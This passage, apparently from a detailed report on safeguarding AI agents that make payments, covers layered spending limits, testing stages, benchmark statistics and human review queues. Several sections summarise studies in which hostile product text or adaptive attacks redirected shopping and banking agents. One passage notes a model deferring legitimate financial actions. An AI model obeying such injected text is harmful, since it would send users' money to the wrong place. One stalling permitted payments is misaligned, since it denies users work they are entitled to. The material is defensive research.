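Some of the checks are narrower than they sound. An empty recipient list allows payments to anyone. The first-payment check applies only to the agent's first payment under a policy, so it won't flag a later payment to a new payee. Each currency has its own budget, so an agent with a limit of 500 in each of two dollar stablecoins can spend $1,000.

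The "any policy" rule is convenient because each policy can grant one specific permission, such as paying $100 to a particular supplier. But a payment that fails a narrow policy can still pass a broader one. Suppose the marketplace lets its invoice agent pay the label printer up to $500, and someone later adds an emergency policy allowing up to $5,000 to any approved supplier. A $4,000 payment to the printer fails the first policy, passes the second and goes through. Wang acknowledges this and relies on the owner not to issue overly broad policies. The design requires a fingerprint or face scan to raise a budget, so someone must at least confirm the change.

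Card issuers usually take the opposite approach. Cross River requires a purchase to pass every control on the account and the card, and Stripe applies the most restrictive of any overlapping spending limits. Under this rule, the $4,000 payment fails because the printer's $500 limit still applies. But if a company uses the rule for permissions, one policy that allows only the printer and another that allows only the packaging supplier would together block both.

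The marketplace can avoid both problems by separating permissions from limits. A payment would need at least one permission that covers it and would have to stay within every limit that applies to the agent, the payee and the company. The emergency policy could then add suppliers without raising the printer's limit. AESP already does something similar when agents create other agents, by also counting a sub-agent's spending against its parent's budget.

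Wang has built the software and written 208 automated tests for it, which check that the code follows the design. The paper reports no results on how well the design stops bad payments. It proposes an experiment with 1,000 unauthorised and 500 legitimate requests, all synthetic, and sets three targets:

- The engine should automatically block at least 90% of the unauthorised requests.
- It should block or send for review no more than 5% of the legitimate ones.
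- It should typically add less than 200 milliseconds to a transaction.

The first target would be weak evidence even if AESP met it. About 950 of the unauthorised requests are designed to break at least one of the eight rules, so an engine that works as written should catch around 95%. The other 50 or so would be a more informative test because they comply with each rule individually, for example by spending the whole daily allowance within minutes. It is also unclear what would count as an automatic block, because AESP sends failed requests to a person.

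### Limits at the company, card issuer, bank and wallet

No single place can enforce every limit, so the marketplace should use several.

| Where | What it can check | Main gap | If a check is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company gateway | Invoice, mandate and totals across all payment rails | Covers only calls that pass through it | Hold, with a small allowance for low-risk payments |
| Card issuer | Amount, type of merchant, country and the card's total | Totals can lag, and later charges can exceed the limit | Decline |
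| Bank | Balance, sanctions lists and account-wide limits | Can't compare the payment with the order | Refuse or delay |
| Blockchain wallet | Amount, recipient and sometimes a running total | Can't confirm facts outside the blockchain | Reject the transaction |

The gateway should set the tightest limits because it has the most information. The outer limits can be slightly looser, such as $6,000 a day at the bank if the gateway allows $5,000. They then rarely interfere with normal payments, but still cap the loss if the gateway has a bug or a thief bypasses it.

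Card limits don't cap spending exactly. Stripe warns that its spending totals may lag by up to 30 seconds, so an agent that makes one $50 purchase a second could spend about $1,500 before the total updates. Tips and fees that arrive later can also push spending over the limit. Cross River's controls don't apply to clearing messages, which confirm a purchase for settlement after the initial approval. Cross River also lets cardholders change their own limits, and anyone who deletes and recreates a limit resets its counter. An agent that uses a card should therefore have no access to the card's settings.

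*SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments*, by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, describes blockchain contracts that restrict which functions an agent may call, as well as token allowances and smart wallets. But combining payment rails can remove a check. For example, Bridge's developer documentation describes cards that draw money from a blockchain wallet at the moment of purchase. Bridge checks that the wallet has given permission and has enough funds, but by default the company can't approve or refuse each purchase in real time, because blockchain transactions take too long to submit.

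### When a check doesn't answer

A card purchase leaves little time for checks. According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, Stripe first checks the balance, the card's status and its spending limits, and then sends the request to the company's own system, if one is connected. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* explains that if that system doesn't respond within two seconds, Stripe approves or declines the purchase according to a setting the company chose in advance. Agents' cards should be set to decline in that case.

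Two seconds may be too short for a full fraud check, so the gateway should finish its checks before it gives the agent a card. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* offers single-use cards that suit this arrangement. When the agent uses the card, the company's system only has to confirm that the purchase matches the one the gateway approved.

When a check inside the gateway can't be completed, the right response depends on which check it is. If the gateway can't identify the agent, it should deny the call. If it can't read the mandate, reach the payee records or make a reservation, it should hold the payment whatever the amount, because it can't confirm that the company authorised the payment or that the money is still available. It should also hold payments when the sanctions service is down, since even a small payment to a sanctioned person may be illegal.

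The gateway can be more flexible when fraud scoring is down. It could continue to allow tier 1 payments (those that could do at most $100 of harm) to established payees, up to a total of perhaps $500 for the whole outage, and hold the rest. The total needs a limit because an attacker might overload the fraud service on purpose and then send many small payments.

At 200,000 calls a day, a ten-minute outage affects about 1,400 calls. Sending them all to human reviewers would overwhelm the review queue, so the gateway should rerun the missing check when the service returns and send reviewers only the calls that still need a decision. Meanwhile, it should give the agent the same reply as for any other held call.

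If the gateway fails, the agents' payments stop. Some invoices will be paid late, and staff may have to pay urgent ones by hand through the bank's website. Giving the agents a spare bank key would avoid the delay, but a thief could then get around every limit by making the gateway fail.

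## Testing agents before they handle real money

A gateway can enforce every limit and still let the invoice agent pay the wrong bill if the supplier is approved and the amount is within the limits. The marketplace therefore needs to find out how often its agents propose such payments before one goes through. It can test agents in stages, giving each one more authority only when its results justify it.

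### Five stages and the evidence for leaving them

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on systems that learn by trial and error, recommends a sequence that suits payments too. Offline tests, simulation and replay come first. In "shadow mode", the new system then records what it would have done while the existing one stays in charge. A limited live release follows, and full release waits until the operator has tested monitoring and rollback. For the marketplace's invoice agent, the stages might look like this, with invented pass marks:

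| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated accounts | Works in a copy of the company's systems with no real money | 200 hard cases, each handled correctly in five runs out of five |
| Replay of past cases | Processes 3,000 old invoices, using only what staff knew on the day | No wrong payments, even on known frauds and duplicates |
| Comparison with staff | Proposes payments while staff pay as usual | 30,000 proposals, including a month-end, with no wrong payments |
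| Small live caps | Pays up to $100 at a time and $2,000 a day | 60 days without a wrong payment, and a successful test of stopping the agent |
| Wider limits | Pays within caps that double at each step | The same live evidence again at every step |

The simulated cases should include rules that change. In a test from *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a supervisor asks an agent to register a payment of 86,400 and approve it if it is within the supervisor's limit. The first policy file gives a limit of 100,000, but a later notice lowers it to 50,000. The agent should register the payment and leave the approval to the finance manager. Other cases should lack something the agent needs. In one of the 50 banking tasks in *Bank-World* (2026), the agent has to ask an account's co-owner for missing instructions about a refund.

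The simulated bank also has to fail sometimes, because one that always answers would hide double payments caused by retries. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) uses test traffic generated partly from production data. In that traffic, 20.3% of settlements fail, agents retry 70% of those, and 65% of the retries pay twice because they don't reuse the idempotency key. That makes about nine double payments per 100 settlements, with no attacker involved. One agent made most of the payments in the production data, so the rate is a poor guide to other companies.

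Replay uses real invoices, but the old decisions aren't always right. If staff paid a fake invoice last year and nobody noticed, an agent that refuses it will seem to have made a mistake. Replay also can't show how a supplier would have answered a question that nobody asked.

Comparing the agent's decisions with those of staff fills some of these gaps. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a similar stage in customer support, where staff accept or override each action the system proposes. For payments, it would be safer for staff to decide before seeing the proposal, since people may approve a plausible suggestion out of habit. A second person should then judge every disagreement without knowing which answer came from the agent. That person should also check a sample of the agreements, because staff and the agent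 can miss the same fraud.

Before the first live payment, the marketplace should write down what would end the trial, such as one payment to an unapproved account or two duplicates in a week. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends predefined stopping criteria for limited releases. Without them, a team that wants to launch can explain away each error.

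### What agents have done in payment tests

The 2024 benchmark AgentDojo made it common to test whether hostile text can redirect an agent's bank payments. Its banking section has 144 test cases, each pairing an ordinary task with an attack, according to *SecOPD* (2026). Some newer models resist AgentDojo's standard attacks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ran 20 of the banking cases on each of two 2026 models, and no attack succeeded, even without a safeguard.

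Tests designed around shopping give worse results. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on AP2, the signed-mandate protocol, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked it for basketball shoes ten times with honest product descriptions and ten times with a hostile description planted for one product. The agent ranked that product first in all ten hostile trials and none of the honest ones. In two of ten further trials, a malicious user got the agent to reveal another customer's data. With so few trials, the true rate of that attack could be from about 3% to 56%. The study tested no safeguards.

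*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports a larger set of tests on AP2's sample shopping agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, hostile product text corrupted the signed order in 56% of 50 trials, for example by changing a price or adding an item. A separate test measured how often models recommended the more expensive product when the text only made misleading claims about the products. The rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% across seventeen Google models, and was 41.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. These rates are for recommendations, not completed payments, and a person who has to approve the order might still notice the problem.

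Louck and colleagues also applied two of AP2's limits to manipulated orders they had recorded from 27 models. A list of allowed payees rejected all 634 orders that sent money to the wrong account. A maximum set at the expected price rejected all 534 orders with an inflated price, but it accepted all 597 with an unrequested extra, because the total stayed the same. Comparing each order with the listing the agent had seen would catch the extras. None of the structural checks rejected any of 68 orders in which the agent had been persuaded to buy the more expensive product. Everything in those orders was genuine, as with the marketplace's useless server-hours in Singapore.

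*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports the largest test of a payment safeguard. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the safeguard. In a public contest with $6,500 in prizes, people tried to make a simulated bank's agent pay recipients outside its policy. Uchibeke replayed their 4,371 attempts on 14 models, with and without fixed code that checked each payment against the policy. Where the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models alone made forbidden payments in 140 of 76,842 trials (0.18%). With the check, they made none in 69,297 trials, while 25,370 trials still included a successful payment.

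The zero was largely to be expected, because code that compares a recipient with a list should reject any recipient who isn't on it. The more useful finding is that the check worked without stopping all payments. However, every request in the replay came from an attacker, so the results don't show how often the check would block an honest customer. *aiAuthZ* gives a hint, reporting that its strict list of payees cut success on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

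Agents can also spend badly when nobody attacks them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent, and ran every experiment five times. Models chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. If a later offer is cheaper, the customer pays more than necessary.

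The same project tested agents against fake credentials, fake reviews and hostile instructions in business descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while hostile instructions often redirected all payments from GPT-4o and two small open models. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and the businesses were synthetic, so the differences between models are more informative than the exact rates.

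Agents often fail at ordinary banking tasks even when no one is attacking them. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) introduced a benchmark in which agents serve simulated bank customers and have to find the right procedure among 698 documents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites published results in which leading models completed around 25% of the 97 tasks, and the best completed only about 40% when the prompt already contained the relevant documents. Newer models may do better, and many failures don't involve a wrong payment. The benchmark's main score also counts a task only if the agent succeeds in every one of several runs, so an agent with a 90% chance of success each time would pass four independent runs only 66% of the time.

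### How far a clean test reaches

Suppose the invoice agent makes no wrong payments in 3,000 test cases. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean result in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If an agent makes no errors in 3,000 test cases, the upper bound on its error rate is about 0.1%. If the rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no errors would be less than 5%. At 200,000 calls a day, the test therefore can't rule out 200 wrong payments a day, though the true number may be far lower.

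The marketplace needs about 30,000 test cases without an error to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, and even that rate would allow 20 wrong payments a day. If one case goes wrong, the total needed rises to about 47,000. After fixing the fault, the team needs new cases, because it has adjusted the agent to pass the old ones.

Comparing the agent's decisions with those of staff is probably the cheapest way to collect that many cases, since staff have to decide on the invoices anyway. At a hypothetical 1,000 supplier invoices a day, it would take a month. The small live stage can't replace this comparison, because spending $2,000 a day in payments of $100 would produce only 1,200 payments in 60 days. Even if none of them were wrong, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.25%. The live stage is mainly useful for finding problems with the real bank connection.

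Each type of payment also needs its own count. If 29,000 of the 30,000 clean cases were refunds and 1,000 were invoices, the bound for invoices would still be 0.3%.

The calculation fails when cases aren't independent. Uchibeke's 69,297 clean trials would give a bound of 0.0043% if they were independent, but they came from only 790 contest sessions, and attempts within a session resemble each other. Counting sessions instead gives a bound of 0.38%, almost 90 times higher. Without the check, a single session produced 67 of the 140 failures, which shows how much failures can cluster. Similarly, if the marketplace's 3,000 test invoices used only 50 templates, up to about 6% of templates could still cause errors, and one misread template could affect every invoice from a large supplier.

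### Why live results differ from test results

The model may change after the test. When Louck and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share of trials in which misleading product claims worked rose from 23.3% to 73.3%. A company that made this upgrade assuming newer models are safer would have made its agent about three times as likely to be misled by such claims.

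Attackers also adapt, whereas most test sets stay the same. When Louck and colleagues reworded one attack over three rounds against the same model, its success rate rose from 32% to 60% and then 90%. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks in response to a system's defences. In its tests with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, a filter stopped every fixed attack, but adaptive attacks still succeeded in 13.2% of banking tests. The filter also cut the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%, which most companies would find unacceptable.

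Vague instructions make the agent easier to manipulate. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user fully specified the task and 66.7% of the time when the request was most open-ended about the action to take. An agent may therefore look safer in tests written by careful engineers than it is when busy staff use it.

How text reaches the agent also matters. Google's consumer assistant ignored a misleading product claim in all eight trials where the researchers pasted it into the chat, but followed the claim in all twelve where the assistant fetched it from a web page. The marketplace should therefore send its test invoices through the real email inbox and document reader.

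An agent can get a perfect security score by doing very little. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every attack under its default prompt, but it often put off financial actions when the instructions were incomplete. The researchers had to tell it to act without asking for clarification before they could test it properly. A test report should show how many legitimate payments the agent completed as well as how many bad ones it made.

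Finally, attacks make up a much larger share of a security test than of normal traffic. If 1% of the marketplace's calls contained an attack and 0.18% of those attacks succeeded, it would make about four manipulated payments a day, not 360. But thieves repeat what works, so one successful method could quickly make that estimate too low. The marketplace needs separate error rates for normal and hostile traffic, and it will use them to decide which payments should wait for human review.

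### Changes that require a new test

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, list 48 threats to AP2, including the unnoticed replacement of a model and prompts that drift between releases. Neither needs an attacker, and either can make old test results worthless. The marketplace could use these rules:

| Change | Why old results may no longer apply | Restart from |
|---|---|---|
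| New model, model version or sampling setting | Resistance to manipulation can fall sharply | Simulated accounts |
| Edited prompt | The agent may act where it used to ask | Simulated accounts |
| New tool, API behaviour or payment rail | Retries and errors may have different effects | Simulated accounts |
| New or changed safeguard | It may block good payments or make attacks easier | Simulated accounts |
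| Changed policy or approval limit | The agent may follow the old rule | Replay, with answers corrected for the new rule |
| New country, language or type of supplier | Past cases don't cover it | Comparison with staff |
| Higher cap or more payees | Larger payments may involve different documents | Small live caps for the added authority |
| A loss, near miss or newly published attack | The test set lacked this case | Simulated accounts, with the case added |

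Adding a safeguard is a reason to retest an agent, because the safeguard may make some attacks more likely to succeed. *aiAuthZ* found that AgentDojo's built-in defence raised the number of successful attacks on one model from zero to two in 20, although with so few cases the increase could be chance.

Some changes happen without any action by the marketplace, such as when a provider updates a model but keeps its name. The marketplace should request a fixed version where the provider offers one, and run a standard set of cases every day. With 300 cases, it would quickly notice a change as large as the one between the two Gemini models. But if the error rate rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, each daily run would have only about a 26% chance of showing an error, so staff also need to keep checking a random sample of live payments.

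## Choosing which payments wait for a person

Testing gives the marketplace an estimate of how often its agents propose a wrong payment, but someone still has to decide which payments a person should check before the money leaves. Some bankers want a person to approve every payment. The designers of signed mandates and prepaid wallets would rather have the person approve a set of limits once and then let the agent pay within them.

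### The case for approving every payment

Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, told CNBC on 14 October 2026 that the bank was working with AI providers to ensure that a person authorises money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. The bank also wants customers to be able to trace money an agent has moved, The Paypers reports.

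The best argument for this policy is that someone approving a payment at the last moment knows things nobody knew when the agent got its instructions, such as the actual seller, price and bank account. The marketplace's head of infrastructure would probably have noticed that the $1,900 block of server-hours was in Singapore, even though the purchase met every term of the mandate. The user may also have changed their mind. TechRadar's opinion piece *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue* argues for asking permission every time, so that an agent can't treat an earlier remark as authority for a transfer today.

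Approval also lets the customer catch a mistake before the money moves. "There's really no undo button on a wire transfer," Danny Lohrfink, cofounder of Wealth.com, says in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*. An attacker who takes over the agent through prompt injection can't supply the customer's fingerprint. If the payment is later disputed, the bank can show that the customer agreed to it specifically, so nobody has to argue about whether a general instruction covered it.

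Checking every payment is little work for the customers Moynihan has in mind. Someone who makes ten transfers a month can review them all in a few minutes, and many people seem to want to. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that consumers want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase. Inc. Russia cites Kantar research in which more than half of shoppers preferred to make the final decision themselves.

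### The case for approving once

Nobody can read 200,000 calls a day. Even at much lower volumes, a manager who has approved ninety correct payments may approve the next one without reading it. That approval delays the payment and records who approved it, but provides little protection. With a mandate, the manager sets the limits carefully once, and ordinary code applies them to every payment. The agent can also act while its principal is asleep, for example when a ticket goes on sale at 3 a.m.

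A fixed limit also gives a better guarantee about the worst case. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) describes prepaid "AI wallets" that let an agent pay within a capped budget without anyone approving each transaction. Such a wallet can lose at most its balance, as with Robinhood's separate accounts for agents. Approving each payment sets no such limit, because a tired manager can approve $84,000 for an $8,400 invoice. *x402 agent spending controls*, from the wallet company Fireblocks, likewise describes the balance that a company gives an agent as a "hard ceiling" on its spending. AP2's autonomous mode sets a similar bound through signed limits, provided somebody keeps the running total.

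A prepaid wallet works well for many small purchases, but to pay an $80,000 invoice it has to hold at least $80,000, and then its balance offers much less protection. Approving each payment works well when payments are large and rare. The marketplace makes both kinds of payment, so it has no reason to use either policy for everything.

### What users of Stripe's wallet approve

When Stripe's Link wallet for agents launched in April 2026, customers had to approve every purchase. According to Stripe's developer guide, *Enable agents to spend*, the agent sends a "spend request" with an amount and an explanation of at least 100 characters, which the customer reads before deciding. Listing the items, tax and shipping is optional. The customer approves with a passkey, face scan or fingerprint. Link doesn't accept passwords, to ensure that only a human can approve. The agent then gets a single-use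 payment credential. If it needs to spend more, the customer has to approve the new total.

The weak point is that the customer relies on information from the agent. The agent writes the explanation, and when it pays with a virtual card, it also supplies the seller's name and web address. A manipulated agent could describe running shoes while it buys gift cards. When the agent pays with one of Stripe's tokens, Link identifies the seller, so the customer has at least one fact that the agent can't invent.

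The approval also covers less than customers might assume. Link's FAQ, as of late November 2026, calls it "only an approval of the proposed spend amount" and makes users responsible even if the agent accidentally buys a different product. A customer who approves a request describing $131 running shoes has therefore agreed to a purchase of up to $131. The approval resembles a small mandate for one purchase that limits the amount but not the goods. Meta's Muse agent uses the same wallet, and its users approve the transaction total in the chat, according to Stripe.

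How long the customer has to respond is unclear. The FAQ gives 30 minutes in one answer and 10 in another. The developer guide gives 30, but Stripe's command-line tool stops waiting after 10 minutes by default. An agent using that default could give up while the customer can still approve, then send a second request for the same purchase. The FAQ warns that repeated retries can create duplicate or stuck requests.

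Stripe planned from the start to loosen the rule that users must approve every purchase, according to its launch post. By early December, Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* offered users a choice between approving the amount of each purchase and approving a budget. The FAQ still required approval of every purchase. It may be out of date, or the budget option may not be open to everyone. Selected US users can also deposit money in advance for purchases by Instinct, an AI shopping service, according to BTC-ECHO's *Stripe setzt beim Bezahlen mit KI-Agenten auf Stablecoins*.

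For companies, Stripe's approval rules vary by product. Anthropic's Claude Duet, an app for small businesses that buys through Link, needs the owner's approval for each purchase (The Paypers, *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet*). With Stripe Treasury for agents, which can settle invoices and move funds, the company decides when a person must approve (The Paypers, *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents*, 2026). Vlad Stan, the only employee of the children's platform Kubrio, plans to let his agent pay contractors through Treasury but will approve every payment himself. That seems sensible for a one-person business, but the marketplace needs a way to decide which payments a person should approve.

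### When a hold is worth its cost

Four quantities matter. Let p be the chance that a payment is wrong, L the loss the company couldn't recover, d the chance that a reviewer notices the error, and c the cost of review and delay. Without review, the expected loss is pL. A reviewer who catches a share d of the errors reduces it to p(1 − d)L, at a cost of c. Holding the payment is worthwhile if:

pL > p(1 − d)L + c

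which simplifies to:

p × L × d > c

Dividing both sides by p × d gives the smallest loss that justifies a hold, c / (p × d). Suppose that reviewers notice 70% of errors and a hold costs $5. With invented error rates, the thresholds are:

| Payee | p | Hold if the unrecoverable loss exceeds | Equivalent payment if the company normally recovers 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 0.0001 | $71,400 | $357,000 |
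| New | 0.01 | $714 | $3,570 |
| Established, but bank details changed yesterday | 0.05 | $143 | $714 |

The values in the last column are five times those in the column before it, because the company loses only a fifth of each wrong payment. The same invoice can therefore need a hold on one payment rail but not on another.

The packaging supplier's $8,400 invoice is paid by a method that allows no recovery. Reviewing the payment costs $5 and saves an average of 59 cents if the supplier is established, or $294 if the supplier's bank details changed yesterday.

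The marketplace can also use the formula to correct its risk tiers. Tier 3 includes every payment that could lose more than $10,000, but reviewing a $20,000 payment to an established supplier saves only $1.40 on average. The marketplace could exempt payments to established suppliers from review, up to some ceiling. It should keep the tiers for calls such as adding a payee, where the loss depends on later payments and L is mostly guesswork.

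### What a delay can cost

A flat $5 per hold is often the wrong estimate, because the cost of delay can grow with the payment. Suppose a supplier gives a 1% discount for prompt payment, and a hold has a 1 in 100 chance of missing the deadline. The delay then costs an average of 0.01% of the invoice. For an established payee, review saves at most 0.007% of the invoice (0.0001 × 0.7), so a hold loses money at any size. For a new payee, review saves 0.7%, so the threshold for holding a payment rises only from $714 to about $725.

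Delaying one payment can also disrupt others. The liquidity risk Davidovic and Tourpe warn about arises because companies optimise their payment flows as a whole. A delay can also make hedging less effective. If the marketplace's agent tries to move $300,000 between company accounts at 10:00 to fund seller payouts at noon, and the transfer waits for a reviewer until 13:00, the payouts fail for lack of money. The value of c for that transfer has to include the failed payouts. The gateway could sensibly let transfers between the company's own accounts skip the queue, since the money stays within the company.

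### Where the formula gives bad answers

The accuracy of the thresholds depends on the estimate of p. A test of 3,000 cases with no errors can't rule out an error rate of 0.001, ten times the rate assumed for established payees. That higher rate would lower their threshold from $71,400 to $7,140. A cautious company would use the upper end of the plausible range for p until it has more evidence.

Thieves who learn the threshold can also raise p by sending fake invoices just below it. Suppose the marketplace makes 1,000 payments a month to new payees for amounts just under $714, and ten are wrong. If thieves add 40 fake invoices of $700, then 50 of 1,040 payments are wrong and the threshold should drop to about $149. The thieves can then send invoices for $140. No fixed threshold stays right for long, because p depends partly on the threshold itself.

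Expected loss is also a poor guide when a single error could be disastrous. If a $5 million payment had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, review would save $3.50 on average, so the payment would be released without review under the formula. But losing $5 million might bankrupt the company, and small savings on other payments would not make up for that. The one-in-a-million estimate is also doubtful, because supporting it would take about three million independent test cases without an error.

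L should include harm to anyone affected, not just the company. If the marketplace's contract made sellers bear the cost of misdirected payouts, an L that counted only the company's losses would be zero, and the formula would never hold a payout, however much a seller stood to lose. c should also include harm to anyone affected, because a seller may need a correct payout on time to cover the rent. The law may require a person's involvement regardless of the formula's result. In the UK, people generally have a right to know about automated decisions made without meaningful human review, and to request a human review of them, as Freshfields explains.

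The formula also treats each payment separately, but software errors tend to occur together. Davidovic and Tourpe caution that human review alone isn't sufficient, particularly when time is short or failures cluster. Suppose the agent misreads a supplier's new template and submits 400 payments in ten minutes, nearly all of them wrong. The gateway still uses an error rate of 0.0001 and releases any payment below $71,400. Reviewing all 400 would take 20 hours at three minutes each. Automatically pausing that supplier's payments after the first few signs of trouble would help more than asking reviewers to work faster.

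### Fixed rules and random checks

Fixed rules can cover the cases that the formula handles badly. The marketplace might hold every payment above $250,000, every payment soon after a change of bank details, and any payment that the person affected has asked to have reviewed. These rules don't need an estimate of p, and staff can explain them to an auditor in a sentence. But they become outdated, and a thief can learn them as easily as a threshold.

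Random checks make the outcome harder to predict. Suppose the gateway also holds a random one in five payments to new payees below the threshold. If reviewers notice 70% of errors, each fake invoice has a 14% chance of discovery. The rolling limit of $3,000 per payee lets a thief send four invoices of $700, and the chance that a reviewer catches at least one is about 45%. Reviewing a $700 payment to a new payee saves an average of $4.90 and costs $5, so the deterrent has a net cost of about ten cents per review. The random choice has to happen in the gateway, where the agent can't see or influence it.

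Random checks are also the best way to keep p up to date. If staff review only held payments, they learn about errors among released payments only when somebody complains, and an accomplice who receives stolen money won't complain. A random sample of released payments avoids this bias. Staff can check the sample after the money has gone, which gives the same information about p without delaying payments but can't stop the bad ones.

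Rare errors take a long time to measure this way. If the marketplace checked 200 released payments a day for 30 days and found nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be about 0.07%, after allowing for the 30% of errors that reviewers miss. A sudden failure would show up much sooner, because if the error rate jumped to 1%, reviewers would find one or two wrong payments a day. The company can improve the estimate by sampling risky groups more heavily, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling. If it checks one in 20 payments to new payees, each error it finds among them counts as about 20 in the estimate.

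### Approving a payment, a batch, a plan or an exception

A person can approve several payments at once, and what the screen shows them affects both d and c.

| What the person approves | What they can see | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| One payment | Payee, amount, account and the reason for paying | Duplicates and split invoices |
| A batch | The total, repeated payees and unusual amounts | Errors in individual documents |
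| A plan | The goal, steps and budget, before the agent acts | Final prices, actual sellers and departures from the plan |
| An exception | The payment that broke a rule, and which rule | Every wrong payment that broke none |

Approving payments one at a time gives reviewers the most detail, if the screen shows the right facts. Stripe Pay, a service for transfers between businesses, requires confirmation of the recipient, amount, currency and funding account before an automated transfer, including one by an agent, according to The Paypers' *Stripe Pay brings free instant B2B transfers via handles*. Those facts would expose a wrong recipient, but they could all be correct for an invoice the company already paid last week. The marketplace's reviewers also need to see the invoice, the purchase order and earlier payments to that supplier, taken from company records rather than the agent's summary.

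Reviewing payments in a batch makes duplicates easier to spot and lowers the cost per payment. If reviewing 50 payments together costs $20, including the cost of delay, each one costs 40 cents. Even if reviewers notice only 30% of errors, reviewing payments to new payees in batches is worthwhile when the potential loss is above about $133, compared with $714 for individual review. But a $9,000 mistake is less than half a percent of a $2 million batch, so the screen should list payments by risk instead of showing only the total. One doubtful payment also shouldn't delay the other 49.

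Reviewing a plan lets a person correct a misunderstanding before the agent spends anything. If the cloud-buying agent had proposed "five blocks of server-hours, two of them in Singapore", the head of infrastructure could have removed those two. But the person approves expected prices and sellers, so the gateway has to compare each payment with the plan and send back any that differ. An agent may have good reason to depart from a plan, such as when a supplier runs out of stock, but if changes are frequent, the person would be back to approving each payment.

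Approving exceptions requires the least human time, because people see only payments that the rules have stopped. Fireblocks describes this arrangement for companies, with a budget, a list of approved vendors, a limit per purchase and an approval step for large amounts. This approach depends heavily on the rules, and reviewers who see only unusual payments may forget what normal ones look like. Adding some of the randomly selected payments to the queue would help prevent this.

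The marketplace could use all four. Its refund agent would need a person only for exceptions and random checks, and its cloud-buying agent would submit a plan before each sale. Staff would review routine supplier invoices in a daily batch, but would individually review any invoice from a new payee that could lose the marketplace more than $714.

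## Running a review queue at machine volume

Suppose the marketplace's rules hold 2% of its 200,000 daily calls for review, or 4,000 a day. The marketplace and all its figures are invented. A reviewer who spends four minutes on each call gets through 15 an hour, so a day's holds take about 267 hours. If each reviewer has six productive hours a day, the company needs 45 reviewers with no slack, or 53 if it wants them busy 85% of the time. Agents also make payments at weekends, so keeping 53 reviewers at work every day requires about 75 on the payroll, before holidays and sickness.

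### One error in 250

At the marketplace's assumed error rate, its agents propose 20 wrong payments a day. If the rules hold 16 of them, the queue contains one error for every 250 calls, compared with one in 10,000 among all calls. Even so, 99.6% of the held calls are false alarms.

If reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see, they stop about 11 wrong payments a day and miss about five. Another four go through because the rules never held them for review, so about nine wrong payments still leave the company each day. Each of the 53 reviewers handles roughly 75 calls a day and sees a real error about once every three working days.

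At $5 a hold, the queue costs $20,000 a day, or nearly $1,800 for each error stopped. It is worth running only if the average wrong payment in it would lose more than that, and a wrong $40 refund would lose far less.

### Why the queue lengthens suddenly

A manager who sees that reviewers are idle for a fifth of the day might conclude that the team could take on more work. The simplest queueing model shows why this is risky. If one reviewer can handle μ calls an hour and λ calls arrive, the average time from arrival to decision, in hours, is:

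1 / (μ − λ)

For a reviewer who handles 15 calls an hour, this gives:

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time busy | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 60 minutes |
| 14.5 | 97% | 2 hours |
| 15 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Increasing arrivals from 12 calls to 14 adds a sixth to the work but triples the time to a decision. Calls arrive unevenly, and a reviewer with little spare time can't catch up after one busy spell before the next begins.

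The model assumes that a single reviewer takes calls in order, that calls arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times vary widely around their average, and that no call expires. The marketplace's queue is better in one respect, because 53 people share it. If its 4,000 holds arrived at a steady average rate over the reviewers' six hours, a similar model for a shared queue would give an average wait of a few seconds.

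The assumption about independence is the dangerous one. If the gateway held all 400 payments from a misread supplier template, they would reach the queue within ten minutes. The 53 reviewers can handle 795 calls an hour and normally receive 667, so with room for 128 more they would need about three hours to clear the burst. A team of 45 would look almost as capable on an ordinary day, but it has room for only eight more calls an hour and would need about 48 hours of reviewing, or eight working days.

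### Warnings and approvals that changed nothing

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, creating a $444 billion order. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the software listed 711 warnings in one pop-up box, of which only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. A single button overrode every warning that a trader was allowed to override, and the trader clicked it without reading them all.

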